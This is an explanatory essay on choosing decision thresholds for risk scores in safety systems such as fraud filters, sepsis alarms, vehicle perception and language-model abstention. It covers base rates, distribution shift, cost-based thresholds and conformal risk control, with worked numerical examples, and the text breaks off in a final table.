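# Setting decision thresholds that keep AI systems safe when conditions change

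## What a decision threshold does

A decision threshold is a cut-off that turns a graded estimate into an action. For example, a bank's software scores how suspicious each card payment looks and blocks those that score above the threshold. A car's emergency brake acts on the estimated chance of a collision, a hospital's alarm system on the estimated chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a chatbot's filter on the estimated chance that a request will lead to harm. Engineers usually choose the threshold using past data, but the system then runs for months or years, through new seasons, new users and sometimes new attackers. Under these new conditions, a threshold that worked on the old data may let dangerous cases through or raise so many false alarms that people stop reacting to them.

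The model gives each case a risk score. A higher score means the case is more dangerous, or that the system's own answer is more likely to be wrong. The system flags every case that scores above the threshold and accepts the rest, so a lower threshold makes it more cautious. Flagging a case may mean raising an alarm, refusing a request, braking or handing over to a person.

Producing the score and deciding how to act on it are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, software often flags a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, but that threshold rarely suits the purpose. Physicians looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, so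 they want a threshold far below 0.5. In the manual's insurance example, the best threshold is around 0.02.

### The operating point and the ROC curve

For example, a system might screen 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are dangerous. At one threshold, it flags 90 of the dangerous cases and accepts the other 10, so its miss rate, the share of dangerous cases it accepts, is 10%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 5%. Together, these two rates are the threshold's operating point on these data. Of the 585 flagged cases, 90 (about 15%) are dangerous.

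Someone who finds 10 missed cases too many can lower the threshold. What that costs depends on how much the scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Rates of 10% and 5% then put the two centres about 2.9 standard deviations apart, and the other operating points follow by calculation:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Dangerous cases caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
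|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 27% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| As in the example | 5% | 10% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Lower | 10% | 5% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Lowest | 20% | 2% | 98 | 1,980 | 5% |

Catching each additional dangerous case adds more false alarms as fewer misses remain. The increase is about 23 false alarms per extra case caught between the first two rows, and more than 300 between the last two.

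A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. A threshold above every score sits at the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, and a threshold below every score sits at the top right, where it flags everything. If the score is no better than chance, the curve follows the diagonal between these corners. If the score is good, the curve bends towards the top left.

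Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. According to scikit-learn, a classifier with a tuned threshold has exactly the same ROC curve as one with the default threshold, because the underlying scores are the same. Raising the curve requires a better score from a better model or a more informative sensor. If the two bell curves were 3.6 standard deviations apart, the system could catch the same 90 dangerous cases with 99 false alarms instead of 495, which no threshold on the weaker score can achieve.

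The usual summary of the whole curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score in the table has an AUROC of about 0.98. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while a system runs at one threshold at a time.

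Because AUROC is an average, two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently, and which one is better depends on where the threshold will be set. In an invented example, the first score places 60% of the dangerous cases above every harmless case and mixes the other 40% evenly with the harmless cases. The second places 60% of the harmless cases below every dangerous case and mixes the other 40% evenly with the dangerous cases. Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.80. The first score can catch 60% of the dangerous cases with no false alarms, while the second must flag 24% of the harmless cases to do the same. To catch 90%, however, the first must flag 75% of the harmless cases and the second only 36%.

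*False Floors* (2026) found something similar among routers, programs that send each request to one of several language models. At a fixed AUROC of 0.80, the same router performed 0.0095 better or 0.0548 worse than its baseline, depending only on the shape of the score distributions. The evidence is indirect because this router takes a minimum over models and applies no threshold. A different baseline would change which settings count as wins, but not the spread between settings.

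### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Neither the ROC curve nor the AUROC depends on how common dangerous cases are, but the share of alarms that are real does. If the model and threshold stay the same, with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the share of cases that are dangerous falls from 1% to 0.1%, then 10 of every 10,000 cases are dangerous and the system catches 9 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so under 2% of its alarms are real.

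In general, if π is the share of dangerous cases, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

When π is small, false alarms from harmless cases make up most of the denominator unless f is very small. If only 0.1% of cases are dangerous, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of its current rate, for 15% of its alarms to be real again. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computers for break-ins.

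The dangerous share can also rise, which matters more for safety. If it rises to 5%, the system catches 450 of 500 dangerous cases and raises 475 false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms are then real, and its users may well be pleased with it. But it also accepts 50 dangerous cases where it used to accept 10, though its miss rate is still 10%. Any claim about a failure rate needs to state its denominator, because the share of dangerous cases missed can stay the same while the number of accidents grows fivefold.

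The AUROC ignores all this, so when dangers are rare many practitioners prefer the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of dangers caught. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area is not generally the better measure for comparing models on rare outcomes, and that it can favour improvements in subpopulations where the outcome is already more frequent. The counts at a given threshold are a safer guide to setting it than either area.

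### Calibration data and exchangeability

The rates in the example come from calibration data, which are cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use to train the model. The developers choose the threshold on these cases rather than on the training cases because a model fits its training cases more closely than new ones. Its scores separate training cases with different outcomes too cleanly, so a threshold chosen on them looks safer than it is.

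Even clean calibration data help only if new cases resemble them, and exchangeability is the standard way to define that resemblance precisely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, its joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since drawing an ace first makes a later ace less likely. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than independent draws from one source. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution. This is not sufficient, because neighbouring frames of a video may have the same distribution and still not be exchangeable, since their order carries information.

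If 99 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it exceeds all the others is exactly 1%. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) names exchangeability of calibration and test data as the main assumption of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn calibration data into guarantees about new cases. If the new cases come from a different distribution, that probability is no longer guaranteed to be 1%.

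### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to choose the threshold and the data the system applies it to. The names for its varieties are inconsistent. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), Moreno-Torres and colleagues first tried to unify the vocabulary in 2012, and new terms have kept appearing since. The underlying distinctions are simpler, and come from two ways of splitting the joint distribution of the input x and the outcome y. The first is p(x)·p(y|x), how common each input is times how likely each outcome is given that input. The second is p(y)·p(x|y), how common each outcome is times how likely each input is given that outcome.

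Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each outcome given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the population around a hospital may age while the risk for a patient of a given age with given symptoms does not change. A score that was a correct probability for every input remains correct. The miss rate at a fixed threshold can still change, because a larger share of the dangerous cases may now score low.

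Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of its patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months but is more common in January. The miss rate and false positive rate at a given threshold therefore don't change, and neither does the ROC curve, so the base-rate arithmetic above is a case of label shift. The score is no longer accurate as a probability, however, because the same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic than it was in summer.

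The relation between input and outcome can also change, which many authors call concept drift. A fraud detector may treat a purchase from a foreign shop as a warning sign, but once many customers shop abroad online, such a purchase is only weak evidence of fraud. This kind of change can make the detector worse at ranking fraudulent purchases above legitimate ones, which worsens the trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms.

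When outcomes are available, a rise in both misses and false alarms shows that the curve has sunk, because moving along a fixed curve reduces one error while increasing the other. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports an example from intensive care, in which a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 was applied to patients from 2017–2019 with the threshold at a 10% risk. Per 100 patients, there was one more miss among the 11 with sepsis and seven more false alarms among the 89 without. These two numbers are not enough to identify which kind of shift was responsible.

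Some changes come from the system's own actions. If a traffic service forecasts a quiet road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this with a map from each model to the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In such cases, deploying a model makes the data it was fitted to out of date. Economists showed in the 1950s that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. Similarly, in machine learning, repeated retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The resulting model may not be the best one available, and data collected while it is deployed will not reveal a better one.

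The problem is harder with an adversary, such as a spammer who rewrites a message until the filter accepts it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts such attacks as performative prediction too, since the input changes in response to the model, and formally that seems right. The motive still matters when setting a threshold. Drivers don't care whether the forecast is wrong, while a spammer looks for exactly the messages that score just low enough to get through, so the miss rate on last year's spam is a poor guide to next year's.

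Real changes tend to be mixtures. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed a sepsis model at a fixed alarm threshold as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. One hospital paused the alerts after its nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. That could explain the higher percentage, but it explains less well why the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show how many of the new alerts were false.

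Some changes do no harm. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes testing whether the current decision has become clearly worse than the best one available, because directly comparing old and new data may raise the alarm over differences that do not affect the decision.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People call all of these changes unpredictable, but what an operator can do about them depends on what remains known.

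When the kind of change is known but its size is not, the method to use is a correction. For example, the clinic knows in August that winter will bring more pneumonia, but not how much more. If it can assume label shift, it can estimate the new frequency from the scores of its January patients before any diagnoses come in, provided that the model can tell sick from healthy patients at least to some degree.

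In other settings, operators know nothing about a change beforehand but see the outcomes later. A parcel company cannot foresee a strike or a flood, but by evening it knows which deliveries were late and can adjust the next day's threshold. It needs a rule for learning from its errors, and it must be able to survive them.

The hardest setting is one where nothing is known and the outcomes stay hidden, as when a filter accepts a harmful request and no one reports it. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a rise from 585 alarms to 925 could have either of two causes, which call for opposite responses. If the dangerous share has risen to 5% and both error rates are unchanged, almost half of the alarms are real and the system is missing 50 dangerous cases. If the dangerous share is still 1% but the false positive rate has risen to 8.4%, about one alarm in ten is real and the system is missing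 10 dangerous cases.

More data of the same sort would not generally help. Lipton and colleagues write that labelled old data and unlabelled new data are not enough to correct a model without some assumption about how the distribution changes. An operator can make such an assumption and accept the risk that it is wrong, or set the threshold lower in advance and accept more false alarms. The remaining option is to have people check a sample of the accepted cases, which takes money and time but reveals some of the outcomes.

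## Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

If both kinds of error have a cost, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the case is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging costs (1 − p)A on average. Accepting it costs pM on average. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pM, which rearranges to

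p > A / (A + M).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Equal costs give the usual software default of 0.5. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be measured in money, hours of work or any other unit.

Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The difference in payoff between the right and wrong actions is A = 20 + 0.02x for a legitimate payment and M = 20 + x for a fraudulent one. The threshold probability of fraud is then 0.40 for a $10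 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known dataset on German loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether the applicant is good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. This mistake distorts the bank's total cost but leaves its threshold for the probability of default at 1/6, because the threshold depends only on the difference between the costs of refusing and lending for each type of customer. The threshold would rise to 2/7 if the bank counted the same profit twice, as a loss when it refuses a good customer and as a gain when it lends to one.

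The costs also determine which operating point is best. In the earlier screening example, with 100 dangerous cases among 10,000, the total costs (counted in false alarms) are:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 9 | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 27 | 99 | 342 | 1,449 | 2,799 |
| As in the example | 10 | 495 | 585 | 995 | 1,495 |
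| Lower | 5 | 990 | 1,035 | 1,240 | 1,490 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1,980 | 1,998 | 2,080 | 2,180 |

If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the one of these thresholds with the lowest weighted total of errors misses 27 of the 100 dangerous cases. Catching more would add about 23 false alarms for each additional case caught, which is more than the nine that a miss counts for.

### Abstaining at a fixed price

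Many systems can also hand a case to a person at a fixed cost H. The expected cost is still pM for accepting and (1 − p)A for flagging, so handing over costs least when p lies between H/M and 1 − H/A. With A = 1, M = 9 and H = 0.5, the system should accept cases below about 0.06, flag those above 0.5 and hand over the rest. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.10. If H reaches AM/(A + M), here 0.9, the two thresholds meet and handing over never lowers the expected cost.

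The rule is simpler when every error costs 1. If the system's most probable answer is correct with probability q, giving it costs 1 − q on average. The system should therefore give that answer if q is at least 1 − H, where H is the cost of abstaining, and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's reject rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. With two possible answers, q is at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if H is above 0.5.

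### Confidence targets for language models

Language models often invent an answer when they do not know one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to grading. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

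They propose to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is correct with probability q then earns q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when q > t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a model should abstain when its risk of error exceeds 0.10, as in the nine-to-one example above. This is also Chow's rule with an abstention price of 1 − t, after rescaling the points so that an error costs 1. (For t = 0.75 the 2025 text gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

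Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Telling the models how they would be graded helped. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Although they were told the threshold, they answered too often because they were less likely to be right than their decisions to answer implied.

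The proposal also does not specify who chooses t in ordinary use, where people rarely state a value. A single penalty treats all errors alike, but Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong elevator capacity limit.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The calculation assumes that the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 10% of cases scored 0.10 turn out to be dangerous, and likewise for every other score. Good ranking doesn't guarantee this. If a programming error halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.10 would now accept cases whose true probability of danger is as high as 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model can still fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones, as it does if it gives every patient the average risk.

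When a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the probability threshold set by the costs of errors. This requires labelled data from the conditions in which the system will run. After conditions change, such data may not exist, and the operator may have only a rough idea of how far off the probabilities are.

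Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive a threshold for scores that may each be off by up to e. It minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the benefit lost by using one threshold instead of the best one in hindsight.

If the cost-based threshold is 0.10 and scores can be off by up to 0.15, the true probability of danger for a case that scores 0.05 can be anything from 0 to 0.20. If it is 0.20, accepting the case is a mistake, and the regret is proportional to the distance from the cost-based threshold, which is 0.10. If it is 0, flagging the case is a mistake with the same regret. The threshold should therefore move down to 0.05, where the largest possible regrets from accepting and flagging are equal. At any higher score, accepting has the larger possible regret, because the true probability cannot be below zero.

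In general, if c is the threshold that the costs imply, then for thresholds in the lower half of the scale:

- if c is at least e, it stays where it is;
- if c is between e/2 and e, it falls to 2c − e;
- if c is below e/2, the system should flag everything.

Near the top of the scale, where false alarms are the expensive error, the formula is mirrored and the threshold rises.

An operator may only be able to limit the average error across all cases, which allows a few scores to be badly wrong. The threshold then falls much faster as the error limit rises. With c = 0.10 and a limit of 0.11, the threshold drops to 0.09 if the limit applies to every score, but to 0.01 if it applies only to the average. This sensitivity is worrying because nobody can predict the average error after a shift to within one percentage point.

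Rothblum and Yona tested the method on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained the model on few patients, the adjusted threshold improved decisions. With more training data, assuming a large error made decisions worse. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to ignore it and treat all of these patients or none. Assuming an average error of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm. But under that assumption, the formula would have doctors treat nearly every patient when the cost-based threshold is below about 0.17 and almost none when it is above 0.83. At those thresholds the method avoids harm by largely ignoring the model's score, which may be right but doesn't show that the score is useful.

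### When the costs are guesses

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach (2019), in *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain*, describe a spam filter whose designers assume that blocking a good message costs a user $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. The threshold is then 0.28/0.32 = 0.875, so a message with an 80% chance of being spam gets through. If the user's real costs are $0.21 and $0.07, the threshold should have been 0.75 and the filter should have blocked the message. (Ferri et al. state the opposite in their text, but their figures support this conclusion.) The model's probability was correct, and the decision was wrong only because the assumed costs were wrong.

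If the operator can at least list the possible costs and their probabilities, the formula uses the average costs. Suppose a miss usually costs as much as five false alarms, but one time in ten it costs as much as 45. The average is 9, which gives a threshold of 0.10, while the usual cost alone would give 0.17. A small chance of a very high-cost miss can therefore justify much more caution. Averaging the thresholds for the two costs, instead of the costs themselves, would give 0.15, which is too high to minimize the average cost.

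Ferri and colleagues study a harder case in which the operator has one estimate of the costs and doesn't know how far to trust it. They model the estimate as a random draw around the true value and vary the uncertainty from none to complete ignorance. They compare ways of setting the threshold, such as applying the cost formula directly or choosing the threshold that would have given the lowest cost on the training data.

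With the cost formula, when all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss equals the model's mean squared error if the costs are known exactly and its mean absolute error if they are completely unknown. For probabilities, the mean absolute error is never smaller than the mean squared error. A model whose scores are all near 0 or 1 and mostly right therefore loses little from not knowing the costs, because few of its decisions depend on exactly where the threshold is.

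A method with a higher expected loss under the assumed threshold can be safer if that assumption is wrong. For one decision tree on a spam dataset, the cost formula gave an expected loss of about 0.1 at an assumed threshold of 0.15, while the threshold tuned on training data gave about 0.2. If the correct threshold was 0.4, the formula's loss rose to just above 0.3, while the tuned threshold's loss fell slightly. This comparison covers only two methods on 1% of a single dataset, so it shows that the reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

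### When the share of dangerous cases is uncertain

Label shift makes calibrated probabilities wrong, and the error can be large. If the share of dangerous cases rises from 1% to 5%, a case that scores 0.10 has a true probability of about 0.37. Flagging every case with a true probability above 0.10 would require lowering the threshold on the old scores to about 0.02. Elkan gives the formula for this correction, but using it requires knowing the new share of dangerous cases.

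When only a range is known for the share of patients who are sick, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose judging medical models by their average performance over that range, weighted by the costs of errors. They adjust each model's scores to each share in the range and give all shares equal weight. They argue that people can specify a range more easily than the parameters of a more elaborate distribution. The model also needs to be calibrated only at scores where a decision might depend on it. In the example, where the share is between 1% and 5%, those scores run from about 0.02 to 0.10.

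Flores and colleagues use the average to compare models, but an operator can also use it to choose a fixed threshold. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, and shares of 1% and 5% are equally likely. In the screening example, the threshold with a 5% false positive rate is best at a share of 1%. But averaged over both shares, its errors are as bad as 1,985 false alarms per 10,000 cases, compared with 1,720 for the threshold with a 10% false positive rate, so the lower threshold is better.

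Averaging over conditions gives little weight to a rare but disastrous one, whereas minimising the worst regret can let that condition alone determine the threshold. I see no purely statistical way to choose between the two methods. The choice depends on whether the operator can withstand one very bad month in exchange for many with low losses.

### The price implied by a threshold

Many people object that a death or a serious injury should not have a price. The usual reply is that every threshold implies one, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Solving the cost formula for the ratio gives

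M / A = (1 − c) / c.

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss is as bad as one false alarm. At 0.10, a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, and at 0.01, as bad as 99. Rothblum and Yona similarly interpret a treatment threshold of 0.05 to mean that treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. They also quote a published example for bowel cancer in which a missed cancer scores −100, a detected one −11 and a needless examination −1. Detecting a cancer therefore raises the score by 89 points, as much as 89 needless examinations lower it, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011.

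If the scores are not calibrated, c has to be the true probability of danger for cases right at the threshold. The share of all alarms that are real is a poor substitute because it includes cases far above the threshold. In the screening example with a 5% false positive rate, the bell curves give a case exactly at the threshold only a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, which implies that a miss is as bad as about 58 false alarms. Using the share of alarms that are real, 15%, would put the figure at about six.

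The reply is correct about the trade-off. An operator who refuses to accept any risk would have to flag every case that might be dangerous. But the reply does not show that the operator endorses the ratio at which its threshold trades extra false alarms for each additional danger caught. A hospital may set its threshold by the number of alerts its nurses can answer, and the ratio is then a by-product that changes with the patients. The ratio also doesn't show who is affected. The people who suffer false alarms may not be the people the system protects, and someone can reasonably object to that distribution whatever the ratio is.

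Calculating the trade-off that a threshold implies between false alarms and missed cases is still useful because it can expose waste. Suppose two hospital wards use calibrated thresholds of 0.10 and 0.01 for the same danger. Dropping ten alarms just above the 0.01 threshold would miss about 0.1 more dangerous cases, while adding ten just below the 0.10 threshold would catch about one more. Making both changes would reduce missed cases by about 0.9 with the same total number of alarms, without requiring anyone to decide what a life is worth.

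The cost rule cannot guarantee that failures will stay below a stated limit. It minimises average cost regardless of the resulting miss rate, which is 27% in the nine-to-one example. The remedies for uncertainty also require someone to supply a range or an error bound in advance, and none of them can show that it still holds after conditions change.

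## Choosing a threshold that keeps failures below a limit

An operator who must keep misses below a stated rate can fix that rate and minimise false alarms. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson analysed this kind of problem in 1933. Their lemma uses the likelihood ratio of a case, which is how many times more common such cases are among the dangerous than among the harmless. Flagging every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off gives the fewest false alarms of any rule that misses at most, say, 1% of dangerous cases. Any score that ranks cases in the same order works equally well, including the true probability of danger. The operator then only needs to find the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the limit.

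In the screening example with two bell curves, a 5% limit on the miss rate leads to a false positive rate of 10%, and a 1% limit leads to 27%. At the 1% limit, catching one more dangerous case would add about 1,200 false alarms. So a limit also implies a tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases, which an operator who never does this calculation won't notice. The lemma also assumes that the operator knows the miss rate at every threshold. In practice the operator must estimate it from calibration data, and a threshold that meets the limit on those data may not meet it on new cases.

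### From a vehicle's risk to a component's limit

For road vehicles, limits come from a chain of reasoning in ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). It covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, because the specification has gaps or a sensor or algorithm does not perform well enough.

Developers start with an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), they rely heavily on records of fatal accidents or studies of everyday driving to define it. They then set a validation target, the number of hours or miles of testing needed to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the goal for automated vehicles as at most one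 collision per million or ten million hours.

A perception error causes a collision only in a critical traffic situation, so a component may fail more often than the vehicle. For example, suppose the goal is one collision per million hours, the car meets 50 obstacles an hour that it must detect, and one missed obstacle in 1,000 leads to a collision. The limit on the miss rate is then

0.000001 / (50 × 0.001) = 0.00002,

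or one miss per 50,000 obstacles. If fog makes a miss ten times as likely to end in a collision, the limit becomes ten times stricter, though the component itself has not changed.

The standard leaves much of this chain to its users. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and triggering condition depend on that term. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) adds that the standard mentions performance targets for components but doesn't define them. Patel and Jung study a detector that finds cars in laser (LiDAR) scans, and their target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong. They take this limit as given because deriving it is part of the safety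 argument for the whole vehicle.

### Limiting the average failure rate

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, turns a limit into a threshold. The operator first fixes a list of candidate thresholds. Each calibration case i has a loss Lᵢ(t) at threshold t, from 0 for no harm to 1 for complete failure. The operator picks the highest, and so least cautious, threshold at which

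[L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new case, whose loss is still unknown, as a complete failure. With 100 dangerous calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the rule permits no misses, because a single miss would give 2/101, or almost 2%. Without the added 1, one miss would meet the limit. With fewer than 99 cases, no candidate passes, so the system has to flag everything.

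The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α if three conditions hold. The next case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, lowering the threshold must never increase the loss, and the most cautious candidate threshold must always meet the limit, as it does if it flags every case.

The proof compares the operator with an imaginary helper who already knows the new case's outcome. The helper picks the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The operator's rule uses 1 in place of the new case's true loss, which can't be larger than 1. Every threshold that passes the operator's test therefore passes the helper's, so the operator's threshold is never higher than the helper's. Since lowering the threshold never increases the loss, the new case's loss under the operator's threshold is at most its loss under the helper's.

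The helper's threshold depends only on which n + 1 cases there are, not on their order. Given that collection of cases, exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at the helper's threshold is therefore the collection's average loss, which the helper chose the threshold to keep at or below α. Since this bound holds for every possible collection, it also holds on average over all of them.

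For simple misses, the result follows from ranks. With 999 dangerous calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the rule allows 9 misses, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. If the candidate thresholds are close enough together, the chosen threshold is just below the tenth-lowest score. The system then misses the next dangerous case if its score is among the ten lowest of all 1,000, which has a probability of exactly 1% when there are no ties.

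The method also works for partial failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels the model missed in each image, and the limit was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 9.87%. They also prove that the method is only slightly more cautious than necessary. If the cases are independent and their losses meet a continuity condition, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), where α is the limit and n is the number of calibration cases.

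Some losses can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose Patel and Jung's detector accepts two detections in a laser scan, one correct and one wrong. If a lower threshold rejects only the correct one, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises from 50% to 100%. For losses like this, the expected loss under conformal risk control can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit is. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one, but this is too cautious unless the original loss almost always falls as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof that the method controls risk into two parts. The first shows that the choice of threshold is stable if the loss falls with the threshold, and the second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. Extending the proof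 to a method for other losses then requires only a new argument for stability.

### Limiting the failure rate of one particular threshold

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes that the expectation in this guarantee is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator who calibrates once may therefore get a threshold with a higher miss rate than average. If many operators each calibrated on 999 independent dangerous cases and allowed 9 misses, their true miss rates would average 1%, but about 46% of operators would have a rate above 1%, and 5% would have a rate above roughly 1.6%.

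This matters less to a company that recalibrates thousands of small systems, because good and bad thresholds balance out across them. A manufacturer that installs one threshold in a million cars can't rely on that averaging, so it would want high confidence that the limit holds for that threshold.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a threshold so that the true failure rate exceeds the limit α with probability at most δ. For each threshold, the method calculates an upper confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true failure rate with probability at least 1 − δ. It then selects the least cautious threshold for which that bound, and the bound for every more cautious threshold, is below α.

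The probability of selecting a threshold whose true failure rate exceeds the limit is at most δ, however many candidates are checked. The procedure can select such a threshold only if the most cautious candidate that exceeds the limit passes. That candidate passes only if its confidence bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

The operator's choice of bound makes a large difference. The simplest bound in the paper, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate. With 999 cases and δ = 0.05, that adds 3.9 percentage points, so even a threshold with no misses could not meet a 1% limit. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which is much tighter, when each case is either a success or a failure.

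*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to losses that can rise as the threshold falls. For each candidate threshold, the operator tests the hypothesis that its failure rate exceeds α. For simple misses, the p-value is the probability of seeing no more misses than the operator saw if the true rate were exactly α. The operator fixes the order of the candidates before looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious, and tests them in turn. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ, and testing stops at the first one that doesn't pass.

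The earlier argument also applies to the first candidate in the order that truly breaks the limit. The operator can choose any threshold that passed, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. A poor order makes the method stop early but does not invalidate it.

With 999 dangerous cases, a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, the two kinds of guarantee give different thresholds:

| Misses among 999 cases | (misses + 1)/1,000 | Passes conformal risk control | p-value | Passes the exact test |
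|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | yes | 0.003 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5% | yes | 0.029 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6% | yes | 0.067 | no |
| 9 | 1.0% | yes | 0.459 | no |
| 10 | 1.1% | no | 0.584 | no |

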